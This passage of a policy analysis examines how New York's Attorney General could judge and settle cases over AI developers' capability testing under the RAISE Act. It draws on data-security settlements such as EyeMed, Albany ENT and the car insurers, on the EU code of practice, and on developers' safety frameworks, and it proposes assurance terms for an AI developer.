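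A capability threshold should also mark the point at which a model could make severe harm noticeably more likely. The quiz company has given no reason to think this happens at 46 correct answers. If human specialists typically score 30, the model could outperform them and still be well below the threshold.

When a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It might filter the model's answers or give access only to vetted customers, and it should have skilled people try to get around these safeguards. The quiz company's test is so weak and its threshold so high that its own rules may never require a safeguard.

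### Looking for an equivalent of multi-factor authentication

The finding against EyeMed was persuasive because multi-factor authentication is a specific, well-known measure that a company can adopt at a reasonable cost, and an investigator can quickly check whether a company uses it. Capability testing has few measures like this.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is more specific about security than about capability tests. Its security appendix lists multi-factor authentication, at least 256-bit encryption for stored model weights, and a review at least every six months of who can access them. For capability tests, it mostly asks for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Experts who agree on whether a login needs a second factor can still disagree about which test meets that standard.

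The best requirement is probably that developers test a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. They can often produce a version that answers dangerous questions instead of refusing them. A developer that tests only the version that refuses may learn how readily the model refuses, but little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. The European code expects evaluators to have access to the less protected version where appropriate, and an investigator could check the test records to see whether they did.

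Some other practices are nearly as easy to check. A developer can test the model with the tools its customers will have, have people attack the safeguards before release, and repeat the tests after a major change to the model. A developer that did none of these things would need a strong justification.

But a test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result, whereas multi-factor authentication stops some attackers by itself. The quiz company could run the same poor quiz with every safeguard removed and learn almost nothing. An enforcer could treat these practices as a minimum, but a developer that followed them all might still have tested badly.

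### What official guidance offers

The European code is the most detailed official benchmark. Developers can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Their tests must bring out the model's abilities at least as fully as the attackers in their own risk scenarios could. Under the European Commission text, the suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days.

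The signatory then compares the results with measurable risk tiers it set in advance. It must add a safety margin in case the tests missed something or attackers defeat the safeguards, and it may go ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. It must also give the EU's AI Office its reasons and describe the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold.

An enforcer could use this code to make a good case against the quiz company, which tested for one danger out of four and made little effort to find the model's full ability. The code is less useful for deciding whether a careful developer has done enough, because the developer chooses and justifies its own tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

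The code also has no legal force in New York. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice. The standard is therefore poor evidence of custom, at least for the period when developers were only starting to adopt it. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the code in 2025. If one of them ran a test to comply with the code in Europe but skipped it for a model released only in the United States, it could hardly claim the test was impractical.

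American guidance is less demanding. In January 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of powerful AI models. It advises developers to anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure that risk and make sure they have managed it before release. The draft would support a finding against a company that had done no testing, but it would do little to settle whether a company's testing was good enough. A company could also fairly point out that the guidance was voluntary and still a draft.

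### Where the developers' own frameworks agree and differ

Developers' frameworks are the obvious place to look for an industry custom. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies and lists capability thresholds as a common element, so a large developer with no thresholds would be out of line with its industry. A comparison of three leading developers with the European code shows that a custom is much harder to find in the details.

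| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Standard for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Required | Required | Required | Risk is acceptable after a safety margin |
| Anthropic | Two thresholds | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | The company explains whether benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | Covered | Covered | Outside the framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk |
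| Google DeepMind | Covered | Covered | Covered, but exploratory | Remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" |

The entries for Anthropic come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Those for OpenAI come from its *Preparedness Framework* and the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI began rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so it is a better guide to the company's thinking in 2025 than to its current practice.

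The companies come closest to agreeing on biological weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Both companies are concerned with what a fairly ordinary person could do with the model's help. An exam score alone can't show that, so an enforcer could criticize the 50-question quiz without choosing between the two definitions.

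Experts disagree much more about manipulation. The European code requires developers to assess it, Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold, and OpenAI decided to deal with persuasion outside its framework. With experts this divided, it would be unfair to call a developer careless for lacking a manipulation threshold. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't list manipulation.

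Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is more awkward, because the Act does list cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. The company tests its models' hacking abilities, as the July incidents showed, but its policy doesn't identify a level of ability that would call for stronger protection. This wouldn't necessarily violate the RAISE Act, because Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from its policy. The Attorney General would have to examine whichever document the company published to comply.

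None of the three companies defines precisely how much protection is enough. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for its "High" capability level "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A commentary on *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The frameworks are therefore better benchmarks for whether a developer should test than for how much risk it may leave unaddressed.

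All three companies may also take competitors' models into account. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic may rely partly on a comparison with the risks other developers' models already pose, but if that comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

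If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, one company's safeguard prevents less harm, which justifies a smaller burden on that company. But if every developer reasons this way, each can point to the others and none has to improve. Hand rejected a similar excuse from the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. The RAISE Act also offers little support for the argument. In the New York State Senate text, the Act's exception for publicly accessible information covers only information available from a source other than a foundation model, its term for any general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use the exception just because a competitor's model would have given the same answer.

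Another possible benchmark is the list in Anthropic's policy of what the company thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold, which appears alongside the company's own plans. Anthropic calls these recommendations ambitious and says it can't commit to following all of them on its own. For the lower biological threshold, for example, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of an earlier version of the policy by the research organization GovAI, concludes that being honest about such limits is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow.

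An enforcer using the EyeMed reasoning might argue that Anthropic knows what adequate protection is because it has described it in writing. The inference would be weaker than in the EyeMed case, where the company was already using the better measure. Anthropic has described a standard that it thinks would work if everyone adopted it, which doesn't show that one company could adopt it alone at a reasonable cost. Treating the recommendations as an admission would also discourage developers from sharing their opinions about good safety practice.

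In about December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more uniform approach, with common capability thresholds and developers showing that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity may be useful for tracking general progress, but an enforcer could make little use of a score that only the developer can calculate.

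### How uncertain the evidence can be

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust. Such an estimate can depend heavily on a few very long tasks, because a strong model completes most of the shorter ones. If a developer set its threshold at a particular time horizon, the same model might pass or fail depending on which long tasks the evaluators included.

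This should make an enforcer cautious about saying that a developer misread its results. It also means that a developer whose evaluators say a number isn't robust can't treat that number as proof that the model is safely below a threshold.

Experiments with people can also give uncertain results. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on constructing a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

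The trial had too few successes for a developer to conclude that AI gives novices no help with biological weapons. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from AI lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points to raising it by about six, and an increase of six points would almost double the rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although those differences could have been chance. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is even weaker evidence about a model released in 2027.

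The trial was still worth running. A model can do well on written biology questions without making a novice much better at laboratory work, and only an experiment like this is likely to show the difference. Written scores alone could lead an enforcer to exaggerate the danger, though a developer who relied only on this trial could understate it.

When the evidence is this uncertain, much depends on whether the developer treats the doubt as a reason for caution. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then paused work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Another company with the same test results might have waited for proof that the model had crossed the threshold before pausing anything. An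 investigator could see the difference between these responses without knowing exactly how capable Astra was.

### The cost test when the probability is a guess

The Sedona Conference's comparison of a safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents is also less reliable when probabilities are small. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. It prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. But an expert could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about a chance this small, which could reverse the conclusion.

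| Reduction in the chance of the loss | Expected harm removed | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | $10,000 | No |
| 0.01 percentage points | $100,000 | No |
| 0.1 percentage points | $1 million | Yes |

The answer changes at 0.02 percentage points, only double the middle estimate of 0.01. No existing test of an AI model is likely to distinguish between the two.

Using only the middle row would be a mistake, though. If the developer thinks the three rows are equally likely, the average benefit is $370,000 and the safeguard is worth buying, even though it isn't in two of them. Uncertainty about a catastrophe can therefore be a reason to spend more on preventing it. But an enforcer could justify almost any safeguard by adding a row with an enormous benefit and no evidence behind it, so each side should have to defend the probabilities it gives the rows.

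The same figures support a stronger argument for testing. Suppose a $50,000 test would reveal which row is correct. The developer would then buy the safeguard only in the third case, where it gains $800,000 after paying for it. That happens one time in three, so the average gain is about $267,000, or $217,000 after the cost of the test. Buying the safeguard without testing gains an average of only $170,000, so the developer should test first.

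A real test won't give such a clear answer, so it will be worth less. But the argument for running it doesn't require knowing the true probability. An enforcer can more confidently criticize a developer for skipping a cheap, informative test than for leaving out the safeguard itself.

Many safeguards also cost far more than $200,000. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A $200 million safeguard would be worth its cost only if it reduced the chance of a $1 billion loss by at least 20 percentage points. But $1 billion is only the minimum for property damage under the RAISE Act's definition, and Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns weapons that could be as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. If the loss were $1 trillion, the same safeguard would need to reduce its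 chance by only 0.02 percentage points. The parties would therefore have to argue about the size of the catastrophe as well as its probability.

### Judging the process and judging the outcome

An enforcer can avoid some of these arguments by examining how the developer made its decision before asking whether the decision was right.

| Judgement | Question about the process | Question about the outcome |
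|---|---|---|
| Choosing dangers | Did the developer leave out a danger that its own staff or its competitors had identified? | Did it test for everything that mattered? |
| Elicitation | Did it test a version with few safeguards and realistic tools? | Did it find the model's full ability? |
| Threshold | Did it set the threshold before seeing the results, and give a reason? | Was the threshold in the right place? |
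| Protection and release | Did it attack its own safeguards, and did anyone act on the results? | Was the remaining risk acceptable? |

The New York Attorney General's method is much better suited to the process questions. Investigators can answer most of them from test plans, results, messages and approval records, much as they used alert histories and vendor reports in the Illuminate case. They can establish that managers cancelled a test their own experts had recommended so they could meet a launch date, or that nobody looked at a bad test result, without knowing how dangerous the model was.

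An investigator should pay particular attention when a company changes a threshold. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds", the company examines the model more closely. If the company concludes that the model is still far from a dangerous level and the risks remain acceptable, it may raise the threshold. This could be a sensible correction if the threshold was too low, but it could also be a way to ignore a warning. The investigator should ask what new evidence justified the change and whether the people who approved it were also responsible for the release date.

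Judging the process also has a weakness, because a company can document a bad decision thoroughly. Suppose a developer runs every recommended test, finds that its model gives dangerous help to novices, records the result carefully and releases the model anyway because a competitor is about to do the same. Its process would look good until the decision to release, and an enforcer who refused to consider the outcome would have to accept that decision.

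It seems better to judge the outcome only when the developer's own evidence makes the answer fairly clear. A court can find that a company shouldn't have released a model whose safeguards repeatedly failed the company's own tests, even without a precise limit on acceptable risk. But if competent experts disagree about whether the remaining risk is 0.01% or 0.02%, the Attorney General's staff are unlikely to know better.

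A written safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could make both kinds of judgement easier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. But even an imperfect safety case would record what the developer believed before the release. That record would protect a company that had been careful from being judged in hindsight, and would make it harder for one that hadn't to invent its reasons later.

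OpenAI's more recent practice suggests that delay is feasible too. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases and says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Another developer could still argue that a delay would cost it too much, but it would have trouble arguing that no company in its position could wait.

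### The debate over a duty of reasonable care

Most of this would matter more if New York required AI developers to take reasonable care. California came close to adopting such a requirement in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The final bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

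The bill would have had courts consider four factors in deciding what was "reasonable": the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None was conclusive. Together they would have let a court find against the quiz company, which follows its protocol perfectly but does badly on the other three factors.

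The best argument for a general duty is that a legislature can't write the right tests into a law in advance. Anthropic says it can't currently specify in much detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold. A statute that prescribed today's tests could be obsolete within a year, while a duty of reasonable care would change as researchers developed better tests. A general duty would also keep developers from protecting themselves by promising less in their frameworks.

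Opponents argue that this flexibility leaves developers unable to tell what the law requires. Hochul raised a similar concern about New York's original bill. In California, critics including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and discourage companies from releasing models openly. That concern is more serious for an open model, because its developer can't update or withdraw copies people have already downloaded. But developers know this before the release, so it seems reasonable to expect them to test open models more.

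Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is mostly about which companies should owe the duty rather than whether reasonable care is a workable standard, so the veto is weaker evidence against the standard than it might seem.

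Legal scholars have disagreed about how well liability controls large risks. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and badly when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it caused or might never be sued. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than the state does, but a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any of them.

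Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence law requires too little of AI developers. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts in negligence cases tend to ask whether a company left out a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have gone ahead at all. He would hold developers liable for some harms even if they had been careful, and would allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. This would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no investigator had thought of. It would also make them pay for accidents that nobody knew how to prevent, which is harder to defend when a model has large public benefits.

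A duty modelled on the SHIELD Act would fall between these positions. It would hold developers to a standard of care, as negligence law does, but a public official could enforce it before anyone was hurt. That would partly solve the problem Shavell raised, that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, if the official could learn about poor testing early enough.

### Starting a case before a catastrophe

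Even the supporters of SB 1047 accepted limits on penalties before harm. Under amendments made in August 2024, California's attorney general could have sought penalties only if a violation had caused actual harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm, partly because officials might impose poor practices while the science of AI safety was still young.

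That concern deserves some weight because an investigator trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may have only competing predictions to judge, whereas one investigating a data breach can see which safeguard failed. An office that challenged every disputed prediction could delay useful models without making anyone safer.

But waiting for harm would defeat the purpose of the duty. A fine can't compensate thousands of dead people, and the company might not survive to pay it. Newsom himself wrote in his veto message that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. New York generally doesn't wait for harm in data security cases. Wegmans, for example, paid a penalty without any evidence that someone had misused its data. The RAISE Act's penalties don't depend on harm either, although they don't cover weak testing that a developer has described honestly.

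The distinction between process and outcome offers a reasonable compromise. The Attorney General can prove that a developer skipped a test or ignored a result whether or not anybody has been hurt. The office could justifiably open an investigation when insiders complain, outside researchers defeat a safeguard, or a developer's published test summaries have gaps. If the only dispute is whether a well-tested model still poses slightly too much risk, the office should need much stronger evidence before it sues.

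## What settlements order and what they cost

If the Attorney General brought a case over an AI developer's testing, the office would probably seek more than a fine. In its data security settlements, companies also agree to change their practices, often for years, and those changes may protect people more than the payment does.

### EyeMed's promises

In its 2022 assurance, EyeMed agreed to run a written information security program with safeguards suited to the size and complexity of its operations, the nature and scope of its activities, and the sensitivity of the information it holds. Section 899-bb expressly allows for these factors only for small businesses, and EyeMed was presumably too large to be one. The New York Attorney General therefore seems to accept that these factors also affect what is reasonable for a bigger company, and other companies can raise this in their own negotiations.

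| Subject | Section 899-bb's examples | What EyeMed promised |
|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Put someone in charge of the program | Employ someone with suitable credentials and expertise in information security |
| Review | Adjust the program as the business or circumstances change | Review the program at least once a year |
| Testing | Regularly test and monitor key controls | Run regular penetration tests (simulated attacks), rate the weaknesses by risk and fix them |
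| Logs | Nothing specific | Keep network logs accessible for at least 90 days and stored for at least a year |
| Logins | Nothing specific | Forbid shared accounts, require multi-factor authentication for administrative and remote access, and change passwords at least every 90 days |
| Deletion | Erase information within a reasonable time once the business no longer needs it | Delete information when there is no reasonable business or legal purpose to keep it |
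| Proof of compliance | None | An officer's certificate within 60 days, then one a year for three years |

The logging promise is the easiest to check. An investigator can ask for a network log from eleven months ago, and if EyeMed has discarded it, the company has broken its promise.

Other terms are less precise. EyeMed's penetration testing only has to be "reasonable" and its monitoring system "appropriate", so a court might find those promises as hard to enforce as the order in *LabMD*. The deletion promise is barely more specific than the statute, and it doesn't address the finding about where EyeMed kept its old emails.

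Companies sometimes agree to terms on practices the office had not faulted, as EyeMed did on penetration testing and encryption. A company can agree to more than a court would be likely to order, which could be important in a case against an AI developer.

The certificate gives a senior officer a reason to check that staff have done the work. The office can demand an extra certificate on 30 days' notice. But the officer's signature adds little if the officer relies on the same people who missed the problem, and EyeMed had already made four improper certifications under Part 500.

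### When a company breaks its promises

If EyeMed breaks the assurance, the Attorney General can sue and rely on the breach as prima facie proof of a violation. If a court finds a breach, EyeMed must also pay the office's costs of proving it. The assurance sets no fixed sum for a breach, so the office would have to ask the court for penalties.

The promises also bind any company that takes over EyeMed. A nonprofit formed by 23andMe's founder bought that company's customer data during its bankruptcy, and the states obtained new security terms from the nonprofit, including an advisory board on data security, according to the New York Attorney General.

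A case about car sales suggests that breaking a settlement can be expensive. Artvoice's *Attorney General James Secures $350,000 from Long Island Nissan Dealers* reports that two dealers overcharged customers who were buying cars they had leased. South Shore Nissan overcharged 120 customers and paid a $31,200 penalty. Route 112 Nissan overcharged 103 and paid $250,000, eight times as much. Route 112 had also violated a 2015 agreement with the Attorney General about deceptive invoices. The office didn't say how much of the penalty was for that violation, but the number of customers can't explain the difference.

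Some recent data security settlements set in advance how much more companies will owe if they violate the terms. Boston Children's Health Physicians (BCHP) and XTIUM must pay $2.1 million to New York and $540,000 to Connecticut. They will owe the two states another $1.3 million if either company violates the terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

The transcription company PJ&A and four related companies face a much larger penalty if they break their promises. They must pay four states at least $300,000, including $100,000 for New York, and could owe another $9.7 million if they fail to meet the terms, as *Medical data breach settlement requires reforms after 4.2 million New Yorkers affected* (2026) explains. But if the first payment is small because the companies can't afford more, the threat of the larger one is less convincing than it looks.

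### Outside assessments at Albany ENT

Albany ENT & Allergy Services, a medical practice, suffered two ransomware attacks ten days apart in 2023. It relied on outside vendors for its security, and the employee who dealt with them had no IT experience or training, according to *Albany ENT agrees to spend $2.25M on security program* (2024). After the first attack, a vendor restored the data without finding out how the attackers got in. The Attorney General acted partly under section 899-bb. She found that the practice had not adequately monitored its vendors, which had failed to install critical updates promptly or keep adequate logs.

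The settlement requires annual third-party assessments of the practice's security and the effectiveness of its program, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. An officer's certificate would be poor protection at a company like this, because the officer could sign in good faith without being able to judge the vendors' work.

Connecticut and Massachusetts obtained a similar promise from Comstar, an ambulance billing company. It must have a security assessment every year for three years and send the findings to both states' attorneys general, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $515,000 Settlement with Ambulance Billing Vendor* (2026). If companies didn't have to send the findings, they could ignore a critical report without the enforcer knowing.

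Albany ENT also agreed to pay $1 million in penalties and costs, but New York will suspend half if the practice spends $2.25 million on security over five years. The New York State Dental Association's *NYSAG Takes Action Against Health Care Provider for Cybersecurity Breach* (2024) reprints the Attorney General's announcement of these terms.

The suspended half is a fairly weak incentive by itself, since $500,000 is much less than $2.25 million. But the practice would have had to spend something on security anyway, and refusing to spend the money would risk another lawsuit. A spending target doesn't ensure the practice spends the money well, which is another reason to have an outside assessor.

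### What companies paid per person

The last column of the table shows what each company paid New York divided by the number of New Yorkers affected. The Attorney General did not set these per-person figures.

| Settlement | Paid to New York | New Yorkers affected | Legal basis or other circumstances | Per person (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ&A and related companies, 2026 | $100,000 | 4.2 million | Large conditional payment not included | $0.02 |
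| Wegmans, 2022 | $400,000 | About 830,000 | Section 899-bb | $0.48 |
| Illuminate, 2025 | $1.7 million | About 1.7 million | Mainly student privacy law | $1.00 |
| 23andMe, 2026 | $705,000 | 305,245 | Bankruptcy | $2.31 |
| Albany ENT, 2024 | $500,000 | 213,935 | Section 899-bb; suspended half not included | $2.34 |
| Zoetop, 2022 | $1.9 million | About 800,000 accounts | Company's promises and response to the breach | About $2.38 |
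| BCHP and XTIUM, 2026 | $2.1 million | About 825,000 | Conditional payment not included | About $2.55 |
| EyeMed, 2022 | $600,000 | 98,632 | Section 899-bb | $6.08 |
| Eight car insurers, October 2025 | $14.2 million | About 825,000 | Investigated with the Department of Financial Services | About $17 |
| Root, March 2025 | $975,000 | About 45,000 | Failure to adopt reasonable safeguards | About $22 |

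Attackers took driver's licence numbers from Root and the eight insurers through online quoting tools like National General's. Root doesn't offer insurance in New York, according to the Attorney General's announcement, republished in *Attorney General James Secures $975,000 from Auto Insurance Company over Data Breach* (Dissent, 2025). The attackers later used some of the stolen numbers to file fraudulent unemployment claims. That may help explain why the insurers paid much more per person than Wegmans, where there was no evidence of misuse.

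The amount paid per person affected also varied widely among the eight insurers, so the New York Attorney General's office clearly wasn't charging a fixed rate. Its *Attorney General James Secures $14.2 Million from Car Insurance Companies* (2025) shows that Infinity and Liberty Mutual each paid $2 million. Infinity had exposed the data of about 245,000 New Yorkers, or about $8 per person, and Liberty Mutual had exposed the data of about 50,000, or about $40 per person.

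Penalties are harder to compare when a second regulator is involved. Orrick's *New York secures over $19 million in settlements from auto insurers* (2025) reports that each of the eight insurers was penalized at least $1.85 million for violating Part 500. The Attorney General's list shows The Hartford paying only $815,000, so Orrick's figures probably describe separate penalties imposed by the Department of Financial Services. In an earlier case, GEICO and Travelers paid $11.3 million over a breach affecting more than 120,000 New Yorkers, according to CollisionWeek's *New York State Secures $11.3 Million from Auto Insurance Companies*. That is about $94 per person affected, but the Attorney General's share was $5.1 million, or about $43 per person.

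The Attorney General also considers ability to pay. HealthAlliance, which runs health care facilities in the Hudson Valley, received a $1.4 million penalty but has to pay only $550,000. Westfair Online reports that the Attorney General suspended the rest because of HealthAlliance's finances and its role in serving areas that lack health care.

The payment to the Attorney General may also be a small part of what a breach costs. EyeMed agreed to pay a total of $12.6 million to the Attorney General, the Department of Financial Services, four other states and the people who sued. That is about $6 for each of the 2.1 million people affected by the breach nationwide, excluding the cost of improving EyeMed's security.

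### What the Attorney General could order under the RAISE Act

Section 899-bb lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction as well as civil penalties, but section 1427 of the RAISE Act mentions only penalties. The $1 million maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the Act's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

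A penalty of this size might be less than what a developer gains by breaking its own framework. Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue expects a new model to bring in $50 million a year. A month of sales is worth about $4.2 million, so the company could skip a promised month of testing, pay the maximum first penalty and still come out ahead. Even a $3 million penalty for a later violation would cost less than the delay. Bad publicity might deter the company, but an order to run the tests would address the problem more directly.

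The Attorney General could seek that order under Executive Law section 63(12), which allows injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality. A developer could answer that the legislature listed the remedies it wanted in section 1427 and left out injunctions. The Attorney General seems to have the better argument, since section 1424, in the New York State Senate text, preserves existing remedies of this kind. But a developer that missed a test only once could argue that its conduct was not "repeated".

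A judge could also order only what the Act requires. An injunction could make a developer carry out the four weeks of testing promised in its framework, but it couldn't make the company with the 50-question quiz adopt a better test, because that company already follows its framework.

A negotiated assurance could go further, because a developer accused of making a misleading statement about its safeguards might agree to better testing to settle the case, as EyeMed agreed to penetration tests. But the office would have less leverage than it had over EyeMed, because a developer facing a $1 million penalty may prefer to pay it.

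Enforcing the promise could also be harder. A developer might rebut the prima facie proof of a violation by showing that the RAISE Act never required the test it skipped. The office could avoid that argument by agreeing on a fixed payment for a breach, as it did with BCHP and XTIUM. It could also have the developer add the test to its published framework, so that skipping it would violate the Act. The assurance could then bar the developer from removing the test later.

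### Terms for an AI developer

An assurance with a developer that had tested its models poorly might include these terms:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the company shall test whether it can help novices make biological weapons and whether it can carry out cyberattacks by itself. The company shall test a version with as few safeguards as possible and with the tools that customers will have.
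2. The company shall repeat the tests after any major change to the model or its safeguards.
3. Before each hacking test, the company shall confirm that the model can't reach outside systems.
4. The company shall keep test transcripts and network logs accessible for 90 days and stored for at least a year.
5. Each year, an outside assessor shall examine whether the company's tests and safeguards work and send the findings to the Attorney General.
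6. Before each release, and once a year for three years, an officer shall certify that the company has complied.

The car insurance cases provide a precedent for the second term. The New York Attorney General found that American Family and Midvale had exposed most of the records after a move between two security systems and had not reasonably tested the affected tools afterward. An AI developer that changes a model's safeguards without retesting the model takes a similar risk.

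The log retention period comes from EyeMed's assurance and seems a sensible minimum. Anthropic found its January 2026 intrusion in August by searching old transcripts, which it could not have done if it had kept them for only 90 days.

The assessor should be able to check some of the work without warning. In an overcharging case, the Attorney General got the retailer Dollar General to agree that an independent auditor will make unannounced visits to each of its New York stores twice per fiscal year, according to Crowell & Moring. An AI assessor could similarly pick a recent test at random and ask for the full record.

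Illinois takes a broader approach in SB 315, its law on AI developers, which requires annual independent audits. These appear to start in 2028, though The Paypers gives the date as 2027. Their main advantage is that they don't depend on an enforcer first finding something wrong. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, and by then the company may already have released an unsafe model.

But an assurance can require the assessor to examine more than whether a developer followed its own framework. Albany ENT's assessor has to consider whether the security program is effective, and an AI assessor with the same task should judge the 50-question quiz ineffective.

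### Terms that go out of date

Some of EyeMed's terms were behind the advice of the time when it signed them. For example, it promised to change passwords at least every 90 days, although the National Institute of Standards and Technology had advised against routine password changes since 2017. People tend to choose weaker passwords when they have to change them often. EyeMed can't drop the rule on its own, because both parties have to agree to any amendment in writing. The assurance gives no end date for the password rule, although the officer's certificates stop after three years.

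The same problem would be worse for AI tests. If an assurance named a particular set of biology questions, developers might train their models in ways that made the score meaningless, or researchers might find a much better test within months. The company would still have to run the old test, and might treat a good score as proof that it had done enough.

EyeMed's promise about stored passwords is more adaptable. The company must protect them with a "reasonable hashing algorithm" suited to risks it knows or should know about, so it can't keep using a method after experts have rejected it. But a promise to run "reasonable" capability tests would bring back most of the disagreement the assurance was supposed to settle.

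A better compromise would be to fix the dangers, deadlines and records in the assurance, and let the outside assessor choose the tests each year. The Attorney General could easily check whether the developer had run those tests. The developer should be able to substitute a different test if it explains in writing why the new one is at least as informative and the assessor agrees. The testing terms should expire after a few years unless both sides renew them, so that the developer doesn't keep running tests that nobody finds useful.
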